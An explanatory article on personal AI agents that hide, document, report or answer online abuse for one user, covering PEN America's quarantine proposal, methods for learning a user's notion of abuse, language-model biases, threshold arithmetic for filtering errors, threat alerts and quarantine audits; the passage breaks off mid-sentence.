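# Personal AI agents that filter, report and answer online abuse for their users

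## What can a personal agent do against online abuse?

Online abuse reaches people through public replies, comment sections, email and private messages. For most of the history of social media, targets could deal with it themselves, ask friends to help, or complain to the platform and wait. A personal agent can now do some of this work. It reads incoming messages and, depending on what its user allows, hides hostile ones, saves copies as evidence, blocks or reports the senders, or writes replies.

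PEN America, a nonprofit that defends free expression, defines online abuse in its Online Harassment Field Manual as harmful online behaviour that targets a person or a group and is either severe or pervasive. Severe abuse can be a single message, such as a death threat or a post that gives out a home address. Pervasive abuse can consist of insults that would each pass for ordinary rudeness but become abuse because they keep coming or because a crowd sends them at once. A filter that judges each message separately will tend to miss pervasive abuse.

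The most frequently cited figures are several years old. *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, a 2025 report by PEN America and Consumer Reports, cites a Pew Research Center survey from January 2021 in which 41% of regular users in the United States had experienced online harassment. Only 18% of Americans in that survey thought platforms did a good or excellent job of addressing it. Women, people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and people whose jobs require them to be visible online are abused disproportionately often. In a survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 73% of the women journalists who answered had experienced online abuse, and 20% reported offline attacks connected with it. Journalists with bad experiences are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so 73% may be too high. In a 2018 survey of women media workers in the United States, cited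 in PEN America's 2021 report *No Excuse for Abuse*, the figure was 63%.

### Tools that act for one person

Platform moderation removes, demotes or labels content for all of a platform's users, while personal moderation changes only what one account sees. As *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) explains, a post that someone removes with a personal tool stays visible to everyone else. Personal tools can work on accounts, such as by muting a sender, or on content, such as by hiding any comment that contains a certain word, whoever wrote it.

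A protective agent is software, usually built on a language model, that filters, documents, reports or answers abuse for one user. That user is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts and whose wishes it should carry out. With a language model, the principal can describe the problem in ordinary prose instead of guessing which words abusers will choose, as a keyword filter requires. *What If Moderation Didn’t Mean Suppression?* (2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension of this type for people with phobias, post-traumatic stress and other sensitivities. Users tell it in conversation what they wish to avoid, and it alters the matching parts of a post while keeping the surrounding context.

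DIY-MOD is also an example of middleware, meaning third-party software between a platform and its users that changes what they see or how they act there. Such software often depends on an API, the interface through which outside programs read from a platform or act on it. A protective agent that a platform built itself would not be middleware. Much middleware also has little to do with abuse. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), for example, is about people who build custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. Barak Richman, a law professor at Duke University, co-wrote an early paper on middleware with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Broadband Breakfast reported that Richman has promoted middleware as a way to deal with hate speech without encroaching on free speech, a claim that others dispute.

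### The spam-folder proposal

The idea behind most of these tools comes from email. In the 1990s junk mail swamped inboxes, and within about a decade every major email provider had a filter that moved it to a separate folder. In *The Internet of Garbage*, Jeong (2015) asked why nobody had put comparable effort into harassment. Jeong argued that harassment in volume, like spam, makes a service useless to the person receiving it, and that a harassment campaign is organized roughly like a botnet, the network of hijacked computers that sends spam. One orchestrator sets off a large number of people who have little interest in the target and often paste in ready-made lines. Jeong also recorded the advice that circulated among targets at the time, which was to turn off the phone and hand their accounts to trusted people, who would check the messages for imminent threats. A protective agent is more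 or less an attempt to have software do this checking.

Jeong did not think anti-spam technology would work if simply pointed at harassers, because the motives and scale differ and a filter for hostile speech is more likely to catch political speech than a filter for pill advertisements is. In 2014 Twitter apparently began to block slurs in replies to a British politician whom white supremacists had targeted, and the harassers switched to asterisks, dashes and pictures of text. Jeong still expected the contest to stay smaller than the one over spam, partly because spammers can use gibberish to get past a filter, whereas harassment has to stay legible to hurt its reader. The argument is good, but it overlooks that a message its target understands can still be unreadable to a machine. In 2016 white supremacists on Twitter put triple parentheses around people's names to mark them as Jewish,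 an example PEN America gives of coded abuse, which a list of banned words would not catch.

In 2021 PEN America turned the comparison into a request to social media companies. Users should get a shield that filters abuse out of feeds, replies and direct messages and puts it in quarantine, a separate folder out of the user's sight that they can still open and review. They should also be able to give trusted allies access to their accounts and to record evidence with one click. The 2025 report with Consumer Reports worked the shield out as a sequence of detection, review and action:

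- In detection, a filter checks each incoming message and either shows it or sends it to quarantine. The filter might use the user's own word list, a model that a community maintains, or machine learning that adapts to the individual.
- In review, the user opens a dashboard, with the messages blurred by default if they prefer, and decides what to do with each. They can leave this to a friend, an employer or a civil society organisation.
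- In action, the user or the ally returns harmless messages to the inbox, reports those that break the platform's rules, and blocks or mutes the accounts behind them.

The user can also leave the messages in quarantine, where they serve as a record. PEN America stresses that quarantine hides messages only from the target, and that it should not replace platform moderation, because that would shift the burden from wealthy companies to the people under attack.

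Any such filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless message that the filter treats as abuse. Jeong retells a case from the early days of spam filtering, when crude filters that rejected any email containing the word "Viagra" blocked messages from an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose name contains the word if the space is removed. A false negative is an abusive message that the filter lets through, like a name in triple parentheses. The *Harmful Content Dashboard*, a design guide that PEN America wrote for the anti-hate organisation ADL, says users should be able to release messages from quarantine and add abuse that the filter missed, though harmless messages will only be released if somebody checks the quarantine folder.

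### Five tasks, in order of authority

In the PEN America design, a person makes every decision after detection. A protective agent could take the ally's place, and the principal's choice of which decisions to hand over would then matter a good deal. The tasks below run from those that give the agent the least authority to those that give it the most, based on whether the agent's action reaches anyone besides the principal and whether the principal can undo it.

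Suppose a newspaper reporter publishes a story about a police shooting, and by the next morning she has received several hundred replies and direct messages. Most are insults, but one is a threat, and one public post gives her home address. Another message, full of swearing, is from a police officer who is furious about the story and wants to tell her what it left out.

The agent can **hide** messages it judges abusive by moving them to a quarantine folder, from which the reporter can restore them. The senders don't notice, and other readers still see the public replies. If the agent has misjudged the officer's message, it stays in the folder until the reporter looks there. That may be too late for her next article, but she hasn't offended anyone or permanently lost anything.

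The agent can document abuse by saving the text of each message with its sender, time and link. PEN America considers such records critical for dealing with employers, the police and courts, and the agent can compile them without making the reporter read several hundred insults. Documenting ranks above hiding here, although a saved copy changes nothing on her screen, because she may share the record with others. Once a police file lists the officer's message as harassment, she cannot easily have it removed.

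**Muting or blocking.** Muting an account hides its posts from the reporter without its owner finding out. Blocking stops the other person from interacting with her at all, and *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) notes that both parties typically know about it. PEN America warns that blocking can escalate abuse from people who crave attention and suggests muting them, but it lists blocking among the measures against a stalker. Neither does much to stop a determined abuser. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, points out that such tools act on the link between two accounts and an abuser can open more. A mistaken block also does more harm than a mistaken quarantine, because the officer discovers that the reporter has shut him out and may no longer want to talk if she unblocks him a week later.

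**Reporting** a post means that the agent makes an accusation, in the reporter's name, to a company that can delete posts and suspend accounts. She needs this done quickly for the post with her address, but the officer could lose his account over a few swear words. Abusers also file coordinated false complaints to get a target's account suspended, which PEN America calls mass reporting. An agent that filed several hundred reports in a night on thin evidence would do something similar by accident.

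**Replying.** The agent answers abusers in the reporter's name, so everyone who reads a reply, including her editor, will assume she wrote it. If she deletes it, other people may still have screenshots. Researchers have begun to build systems that write such replies. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), a language model receives an Instagram conversation and picks one or more response strategies for a user aged 12 to 18, such as appealing to the sender's empathy. Its instructions are to stop the harassment and calm the situation. With some abusers, any reply works against these goals because they want a response.

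The ranking assumes that the agent carries out each task without asking the user. An agent that drafts a reply and waits for approval has less authority than one that blocks accounts on its own.

### Harm that hiding does not cure

Hiding abusive messages requires the least trust from the user, so it is the natural place to start. Whether it helps depends on how a message causes harm. Perspectival harm occurs only if the target sees the message, so a filter can prevent the harm of a private insult by hiding it from her. Global harm occurs whether or not she sees the message. If someone posts a reporter's home address, a filter on her phone doesn't stop other people from reading it. Jeong described this sort of filtering as something that "merely removes an unwilling audience." Doxing, the publication of someone's private details, is dangerous because of the willing audience. After two New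 York Times reporters covered the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, people retaliated by posting the reporters' home addresses, and both had to leave their homes.

The harms that hiding abuse from the user does not prevent also seem to be the ones people fear most. Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu surveyed adult internet users in the United States, who saw more harm in doxing, damage to reputation and the sharing of intimate photos without consent than in other types of harassment. All three depend on what other people see. The survey measured perceived harm, not how often each type happens. A reporter may get a thousand insults for every published address, so hiding the insults is still worthwhile.

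Many messages do both kinds of harm. An insult under her article hurts her if she reads it and may also affect what other readers think of her. A threat frightens her, which is perspectival, but if the threat is real, the danger exists whether or not she reads it, and hiding it takes away her warning. Hiding a post that publishes her address does the same. In January 2015, police came to the home of Israel Galvez, a critic of the Gamergate harassment campaign, in one of a series of "swatting" incidents, in which a caller reports a fake emergency to send armed police to someone's address. The sociologist Katherine Cross, quoted by Jeong, says the visit stayed fairly calm because Galvez had warned the local police after learning that an internet board had published his family's details. A filter that hid this from him would have made him less safe. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment*, its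 edition of the 2025 report, accordingly recommends that the quarantine dashboard flag particularly dangerous content.

This leaves the principal with an awkward tradeoff. Hiding and muting carry little risk, but they address only perspectival harm. To do anything about global harm, the agent has to alert her, gather evidence for someone else to act on, report the post, or answer it publicly, and all of these except the alert require more authority. Much of the remedy is also outside her control, because only the platform can remove the post for everyone. The public appears to recognise the difference. Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed 984 US adults about hate speech, sexual content and violent content. The more respondents thought such material harmed other people, the less they favoured personal tools over moderation for everyone.

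## How does a filter learn what its user regards as abuse?

To hide abuse, a filter needs some idea of what its user regards as abuse, and people often disagree about this. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and for 85% of the comments the five ratings were not all the same.

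The 85% figure overstates the disagreement, because a comment counted as disputed even if four people chose "moderately toxic" and one chose "slightly toxic". The researchers also deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot survey. The ratings were very far apart for only 7.5% of the comments. But even when all five raters found a comment toxic, they almost never chose the same labels for it from a list that included insult, threat and identity attack.

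Some of this variation follows people's circumstances. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets themselves. They were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. But knowing a user's age and religion would help a filter only a little. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted an existing classifier to suit a demographic group, accuracy rose by 21% at best, and for several groups it barely changed. Adjusting it to each person raised accuracy by 86%, though that figure has problems (see below).

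So the filter has to learn from each user what they regard as abuse. The user can list forbidden words, set the sensitivity of a classifier that someone else trained, label examples, or describe the problem to a language model.

### Word lists

A word list catches only the terms its user thought to enter. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of personal moderation on Instagram, points out that basic filters require people to enter every variant of a slur by hand. One creator interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* constantly added new variations of a single ableist phrase.

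In the same study, a disabled creator filtered the word "faker" because commenters kept accusing disabled people of faking their disabilities. A general list of slurs would probably not include that word, and a classifier trained on other people's opinions might well fail to flag it. The creator knew the word was hurtful and could add it to a personal word list.

In *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation*, Jhaver, Chen and colleagues (2022) present FilterBuddy, a tool meant to reduce the work of filtering comments for YouTube creators. The 19 creators they had interviewed struggled to write good filters and keep them organized, largely because they couldn't tell what the filters were catching. In Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*, Jhaver complained that many platforms don't even let users search the rules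 they have set up.

A FilterBuddy user can start from a ready-made category, such as racist or sexist terms, or from another creator's list, and then change the setting for individual phrases. The software generates spelling variants. The user previews the comments a filter would catch before switching it on, and can then have the tool quarantine suspect comments before anyone else reads them. The preview is probably the most useful of these features, since it addresses the complaint from the interviews. However, FilterBuddy still matches text, so in the earlier example of the reporter, it would catch the police officer's sweary message and pass a politely worded one telling her that nobody would miss her.

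### A general classifier with an adjustable threshold

The second method takes the user much less effort. A company trains a classifier on many people's judgements, and the classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an audience is to find it toxic. The user moves a slider to set a threshold, and the filter hides everything that scores above it. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* found that settings that take too much thought can put people off personal moderation altogether, so the low effort is an advantage.

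Kumar and colleagues tested this with the Perspective API, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although none of the five raters found the comment toxic. With a threshold of 0.8, a filter would hide it. At 0.9 the compliment gets through, but so does every real insult that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. (Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake costs the user more, which the next section takes up.)

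The slider changes how many messages the filter hides, but not the order in which the classifier ranks them. It therefore can't correct the ranking for a user who tolerates swearing but hates slurs. Perspective made errors that would affect such a user. Of the comments it most overrated compared with the human raters, 82% contained profanity that people didn't mind, while 39% of those it most underrated were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

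With one threshold for everybody, the classifier matched people's own wishes about what to see 37% of the time. With the slider set to the best threshold for each person, the average was 68%, the 86% improvement mentioned above. This comparison overstates how much the slider helps, because Kumar and colleagues chose the shared threshold to maximise F1 rather than accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that the user wanted hidden) with recall (the share of unwanted messages that the filter flagged). The resulting filter flagged most of the comments. Its reported precision and accuracy imply that a filter that hid nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, not far below the personalised 68%. The researchers also appear to have fitted and scored each person's threshold on the same 20 ratings, which would push the 68% up. For about a fifth of the participants,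 the best threshold was zero, meaning that the filter should hide everything.

*“You” Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that Perspective stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and will end service at the end of the year. Tools that rely on it will need another source of scores, and many will presumably turn to language models.

### Training on the user's own labels

A classifier trained on one person's decisions could in principle learn that person's ranking as well as the right threshold. The user marks a set of messages "hide" or "keep", a learning algorithm looks for features that separate the two groups, and the classifier then sorts new messages. Rahaman and Sen (2026) tested this on several hundred people in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication*. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2019 and archived a lightly revised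 version in 2026. Its classifiers are of the simple statistical kind that people used before large language models.

Rahaman and Sen collected 8,000 tweets containing words associated with harassment, of which 5,231 were usable. Members of their lab sorted these by type and judged 2,382 not to be harassment. About 360 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then read 75 tweets each. They rated how intense the harassment in each tweet was, from "none" to "extreme", and said whether they would want the tweet filtered. Five people judged each tweet, giving some 26,500 responses in total. All five agreed about filtering on only 18% of the tweets, and they split three to two on 45%. If they had answered at random, with yes and no equally likely, all five would have agreed about 6% of the time, so the raters shared some sense of what should be filtered, but not much.

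Rahaman and Sen then trained a personal filter for each rater on about 60 of that person's labels and tested it on tweets left out of the training. For comparison, they trained a general filter on the majority vote for each tweet. The personal filters predicted people's choices better in almost every case. Rahaman and Sen plot accuracy for each person but give no average. The plot has a clear V shape, with accuracy highest for people who wanted nearly everything or nearly nothing hidden. They concede that results for people in the middle were "not stellar".

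The V shape suggests a less flattering explanation, which Rahaman and Sen, to their credit, tested in their second comparison. They used a baseline that learns only whether each user hid more than half of the tweets. If the user did, the baseline hides every tweet, and otherwise it hides none. The table shows how the three trained filters did against this baseline.

| Learning algorithm | Users for whom it beat the baseline | Tied | Users for whom it lost |
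|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 136 | 169 | 52 |
| Support vector machine | 166 | 42 | 149 |
| Random forest | 143 | 83 | 132 |

Naive Bayes, which weighs each word by how often it appeared in the messages the user hid or kept, was the only one of the three with a clear lead. But for 62% of the users it did no better than a rule that ignores the tweet. Rahaman and Sen conclude that people need filters adapted to them, but I think the data support a narrower conclusion. Most of the advantage over the general filter probably came from learning how much each person wanted hidden, which users could also set with a slider. Learning which messages a person wants hidden seems to take more than 60 labels, or a better model.

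Someone under attack would also have to read and label dozens of abusive messages to train a filter meant to spare them from reading such messages. An abuser may try to corrupt the training data. The Mechanical Turk workers were reading tweets aimed at strangers, so it isn't clear that their choices resemble those of a target.

### Rules in plain words

A filter built on a language model puts the user's own description of abuse and an incoming message into a prompt, and the model classifies the message. The reporter might write: "Hide insults about my looks or my family. Keep angry criticism of my work, even if it's full of swearing." With that description, a capable model could keep the officer's message, which a list of swear words or a slider couldn't do reliably. The reporter could also change the rule later by editing a sentence.

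*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with two older ones. In the study, 37 people who were not programmers created moderation filters for themselves in three ways: labelling examples, writing rules, and prompting a language model. Prompting produced the best-performing filters, but people preferred different starting methods in different situations. With all three methods, users found it difficult to correct the mistakes in their first version. Some participants who were prompting in effect returned to the other methods, by pasting examples into the prompt or phrasing it like a set of rules.

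Learning what a user regards as abuse is difficult partly because people often recognise abuse when they see it but can't define it beforehand, and a language model needs a definition. *CHAIRO* (2026), a paper on moderation with language models, reports that the models can judge inconsistently or wrongly when rules are implicit or open to interpretation, and do much better when rules are explicit and precise. An instruction such as "Hide hateful messages" leaves open which messages count as hateful.

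Examples can fill some of the gaps. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of free text. The models received written rules, similar cases that moderators had already decided, or both. The earlier cases generally made Jev better at telling violations from acceptable posts. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without helping it tell the two apart. The rules were for platforms and communities rather than one person, but a personal filter that uses its user's past decisions as examples could have the same problem.

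A follow-up by some of the same researchers combines descriptions with labels. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, built the method into a tool for YouTube creators called Puffin, which works as follows:

1. The user writes a short description of the unwanted comments, or supplies an example, and a language model drafts a fuller version.
2. The model classifies existing comments five times over. Puffin picks out 20 for the user to label, preferring those on which the five verdicts conflict, since the description is probably ambiguous there.
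3. The software revises the description to fit the labels. The result is readable text, with separate lists of what to catch and what to leave alone.
4. When the filter later makes a mistake, the user can explain what was wrong with that one decision, or review a summary of similar mistakes and choose among proposed edits.

Choosing the 20 comments carefully matters because hate speech is rare in most places. The paper cites an estimate that at most 2% of Twitter posts are hate speech, so 20 posts drawn at random would usually contain none. The summaries in the last step save the user from having to go through distressing comments one at a time.

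In a laboratory test with 16 people, this method and a fully automatic one produced filters of about the same quality. All 16 preferred to steer the revisions themselves, although they found it fairly demanding. Ten creators then used Puffin for three weeks and made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and the rest for finding comments they wanted to read. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, made a filter to catch people pushing political agendas or conspiracy theories, which YouTube's own settings could not do.

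The filters did badly when judging a comment required context from outside it. In one thread, two viewers insulted each other, and a creator's filter for personal attacks failed to distinguish these insults from ones aimed at her. Puffin gave the model the text of the comment without the surrounding discussion. The creators also spent an average of three hours each on the study, which is a lot to ask of someone in the middle of a harassment campaign. Ideally, users would set up a protective agent before they need it.

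### A model that stands in for the user

A filter can also save labour by building a profile of the user from a few decisions and having a language model judge new messages as that person would. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a system that does this with several cooperating agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

The profile holds a threshold for each of ten dimensions, including insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence. When a message arrives, a manager agent reads it and consults one to three "experts", which are instructed to act as a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. The manager gives them information from the profile, for instance that the user is extremely sensitive to dehumanising comparisons. If the experts disagree, the manager can consult a "ghost" agent, which simulates the user's reaction.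 A final agent combines the opinions into a decision.

The thresholds move as the user gives feedback. Suppose the user's threshold for insults is 0.6, and the user hides a comment that the experts scored at 0.3. The new threshold is a weighted average of the two numbers:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × observed score

The weight α starts near 0.3 and falls to 0.1 once the user has rated 100 items. The threshold drops to about 0.51 if this is the user's first decision and to 0.57 if it is the hundredth. Leaving a comment visible raises a threshold in the same way, but only if the comment scored more than 0.1 above it. When the user hides a comment, the rule lowers the threshold on every dimension where the comment scored below it. This looks like a mistake to me, because hiding a non-violent insult also makes the filter stricter about violence, which the user never asked for.

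Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on 100 profiles drawn from an existing collection of hate speech ratings, not on live users. F1, averaged over hateful and neutral comments, was 61.8% for a filter that applied one standard to everybody, 74.5% for a single model given the user's profile, and 81.5% for the full set of agents. Nearly two thirds of the improvement thus came from giving a single model the profile, before any other agents were added.

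PRISM missed only 2 of the 752 comments that the raters considered hateful, but it also flagged 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, about a third. The paper defends this as favouring protection, but a user who loses a third of their harmless messages may reasonably doubt that the filter has learned their preferences. In a learning test, the system beat the uniform filter after only two ratings from a user. This is encouraging for people who don't want to label many comments, though the uniform filter was not hard to beat.

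### Why the word "you" matters

Methods that rely on a language model also inherit the model's criteria for abuse, which the user did not choose. Yue and Vance compared seven language models' classifications of comments on news articles with those of human raters, using 1.25 million comments for the largest comparisons. They found that the models tended to wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

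Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when the researchers changed "you" to "they". Among comments that most human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. People also make this error, but far less often. A single human rater, compared with the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%.

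A stricter threshold reduces the number of false positives without removing the bias. When Yue and Vance made each model flag only as many comments as the human raters had, all seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku wrongly rated them as more toxic, and adding the comment being answered as context increased this error. Haiku had the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots.

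Yue and Vance were interested in how researchers measure toxicity across whole websites, but their finding is a bigger problem for a personal filter, because messages to a particular person use "you" so often. A reader might write to the reporter, "You got the date wrong, and you should talk to the witness you left out." That message is useful, but it has the feature that misleads the model, and the officer's message probably does too.

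The study did not test whether a user's written instructions correct the bias. An instruction to let through criticism addressed to the user might help, as might examples of harmless messages that say "you" a lot. A developer would have to check those messages separately, because overall agreement with human raters can be high while the bias persists. When all the models flagged the same number of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with the human raters overall but also exaggerated the toxicity of deeper replies the most.

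## What happens when the filter is wrong?

Most of the messages people receive are harmless, so even a filter with a low error rate can hide more harmless messages than abusive ones. In a made-up example, the reporter receives 2,000 messages in an ordinary week, of which 60 (3%) are abusive. Her filter hides 90% of the abusive messages and 5% of the harmless ones, so it quarantines 54 abusive messages and 97 harmless ones, and lets 6 abusive ones through. Only 36% of the 151 quarantined messages are abusive. Given the bias against the word "you", many of the 97 harmless ones would probably be messages that address her directly, such as readers' corrections.

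The same filter looks much better during an attack. Suppose that in the week after her story on the police shooting, 60% of 2,000 messages are abusive. The filter hides 1,080 abusive messages and 40 harmless ones, so 96% of the quarantine is abuse, although 120 abusive messages still reach her. When the attack dies down, the share of harmless messages in the quarantine rises again, even though the software has not changed.

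Whether the filter is worth having in the ordinary week depends on how much worse it is to miss an abusive message than to hide a harmless one. If they are equally bad, the user is better off without the filter, which hides 97 harmless messages and misses 6 abusive ones, for a total of 103 mistakes, compared with 60 without it. If a miss is four times as bad, the filter's mistakes are equivalent to 121 wrongly hidden messages (97 + 4 × 6), compared with 240 without it (4 × 60). The filter breaks even when a miss is about 1.8 times as bad as hiding a harmless message.

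### Where to set the threshold

Comparing the costs for one message at a time gives a rule for when to hide it. Let p be the probability that the message is abusive, C_hide the cost of hiding a harmless message, and C_miss the cost of showing an abusive one. Hiding is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_hide. Showing the message costs p × C_miss on average. Hiding is cheaper when

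p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_hide

which rearranges to

p > C_hide / (C_hide + C_miss)

If a user thinks reading one abusive message is as bad as having four harmless ones hidden, the filter should hide any message whose probability of being abusive is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. It should then hide a message even if there is a 79% chance that it is harmless.

Spam researchers used the same rule a quarter of a century ago. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, wrote the threshold as λ / (1 + λ), where λ is how many times worse it is to block a legitimate email than to let spam through. They chose λ according to what the filter does with an email it blocks:

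| What the filter does | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email | 999 | 0.999 |
| Returns it, telling the sender how to reach a private address | 9 | 0.9 |
| Flags it but leaves it in the mailbox | 1 | 0.5 |

*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, from the same period, concluded that even an accurate filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but was useful with a safety net. A quarantine folder is such a safety net if somebody opens it. None of the spam thresholds is below 0.5, because a spam email that gets through usually wastes only a few seconds. Abuse can hurt the person who reads it, so a threshold of 0.2 can make sense.

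The harm from a filtering mistake also depends on where the same person receives the message. The reporter depends on tips, so wrongly hiding a direct message harms her more than wrongly hiding a public reply, and she could reasonably set a higher threshold for hiding direct messages. Some products already offer a rough version of this choice. PEN America describes a Reddit filter that lets community moderators choose between catching fewer comments more accurately and catching more comments less accurately.

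The rule only works if p is close to the real probability, and the confidence that a language model reports often isn't. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on identifying hate speech and had them give a confidence score with each answer. For two of the models, low confidence was a good guide to which answers were wrong. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 84% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 0.9, so a filter that used this score to detect errors would miss most of them.

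Scores can also mean different things in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a multilingual toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. The typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would show the typical French sentence and hide the typical Portuguese one. A developer can check for this by collecting messages that scored about 0.2 in each language and counting how many are abusive, which should be about one in five.

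### Threats the user needs to know about

If the filter hides a credible threat, the user loses her warning. The threshold rule doesn't account for this serious harm, because it assumes that hiding an abusive message is harmless. PEN America notes that some people have to sift through banal personal attacks to track credible death threats.

Adding this cost to the calculation shows how much it matters. Let q be the probability that an abusive message is a credible threat, and C_threat the cost of hiding one. The average cost of hiding a message becomes

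(1 − p) × C_hide + p × q × C_threat

Suppose the filter is certain that a message is abusive, so p is 1. As before, wrongly hiding a message does 1 unit of harm and missing an abusive one does 4. Suppose also that hiding a credible threat does 1,000 units of harm. Hiding the message then does less expected harm than showing it only if q, the chance that it is a credible threat, is below 0.4%. If that chance is even 1%, she should learn of the message.

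Changing the threshold for abuse doesn't solve this. An obscene insult and a death threat may both score 0.99, and any sensible threshold would hide both. Some threats contain no abusive words, such as a message that only names her children's school. The agent needs a separate estimate of danger and a way to tell her about it.

The agent could send an alert, using a second classifier that looks only for threats, stalking and published addresses. By the same threshold formula, if missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should alert her whenever the probability of a threat exceeds about 0.1%. A threshold this low makes false alarms hard to avoid. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of her 2,000 weekly messages, she would get about 20 false alarms a week, and she might well stop opening them. A neuroscientist quoted by PEN America explains that uncertainty about whether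 something bad will happen can be harder on the body than knowing that it will. "You may have received a threat" is therefore a poor alert if she can't quickly find out more.

A trusted friend could read the quarantined messages and pass on whatever the user needs to know. A friend knows things a classifier doesn't, such as which streets the user walks down on her way to work. But the friend has to read the abuse, and can't do so at all hours. The friend may also miss a message that only the user would find alarming, such as one that uses a nickname known only to a former partner.

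The agent could also summarise the message without its wording: "An account created on Tuesday named your street and said it would come on Friday." This gives her what she needs to act and spares her the insults, which probably makes it the best default of the three. But a summary repeats any misreading by the model that wrote it. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash described the sentence "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a "hyperbolic expression of frustration", but called the same sentence about a trans person an explicit threat of violence. From a summary based on the first reading, the reporter would learn only that somebody was frustrated. The agent should therefore copy names, places and times exactly and keep the original one click away, and a friend should read the originals of anything that might be a threat.

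### Errors that nobody sees

In the ordinary week, 1,849 messages reach the reporter's inbox, and six of them are abusive. She will notice those six but not the 97 harmless messages in quarantine, because she set up the folder so that she wouldn't have to look at its contents. From her inbox, she would conclude that the filter makes about one mistake in every 300 messages. The senders can't correct her impression, because they don't know that the filter hid their messages and will probably assume she ignored them.

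This becomes worse if the filter learns from her corrections. When it misses abuse, she sees the message and corrects the mistake, and each correction makes the filter stricter. It then hides more harmless messages, which she doesn't see and so doesn't correct. PRISM, which adjusts its thresholds to a user's decisions, would risk this in live use, because it would already have quarantined many of the comments that could make it more lenient. Users can't easily correct many of the preset filters that platforms offer. PEN America complains that people can turn most of them on or off but can't fine-tune them or easily see everything they removed.

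The remedy is to check a random sample of the quarantined messages. Suppose that at least 5% of them are harmless. Then the chance that 59 randomly chosen messages are all abuse is at most 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. So if somebody checks 59 random messages and finds no harmless ones, the reporter can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the quarantined messages are harmless. To allow for one harmless message in the sample, the checker would need to plan to check 93 messages.

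The 5% in this test is a share of the hidden messages, whereas the filter's 5% error rate in the example was a share of the harmless ones. In the ordinary week, 64% of the quarantine was harmless. A random sample of five messages would almost always reveal a problem that large, since all five would be abuse only about once in 200 tries. The 59-message test is much harder to pass. To keep the harmless share of hidden messages below 5% that week, the filter could wrongly hide only 2 of the 1,940 harmless messages. A user who has chosen a threshold of 0.2 has already accepted more mistakes than that and should choose an audit target to match.

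Unfortunately, the better the filter is, the more abuse the person checking the sample has to read. This is another job for a friend, or for a day when the user feels up to it. Checking only the messages that the filter was least sure about would probably catch most of the mistakes, but it can't show how common mistakes are overall. The agent can favour doubtful messages if it still picks at random, records each message's chance of selection, and corrects for those chances afterwards. Yue and Vance's research tool, Threadsafe, uses this method to measure patterns of toxicity in online conversations. Its estimates of straightforward trends are unbiased even if the model that guides the sampling is bad, but it needs a few hundred human labels to give reliable margins of error.

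Sampling is also a poor way to find a rare threat. If the 151 hidden messages include one threat, a random sample of 59 has a 39% chance of containing it, so the agent still needs the separate alert.

### Whose messages the filter gets wrong

A filter can also have a low average error rate in a sample but do much worse with some senders. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Google's Jigsaw unit found in 2017 and 2018 that its models flagged "I am a gay man" as toxic, because "gay" had appeared so often in insults in the training data. Jigsaw addressed this by retraining the models on many positive sentences that contained the word. These findings are about older moderation classifiers. One might expect language models to do better, because they were trained on far more ordinary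 writing by people in these groups.

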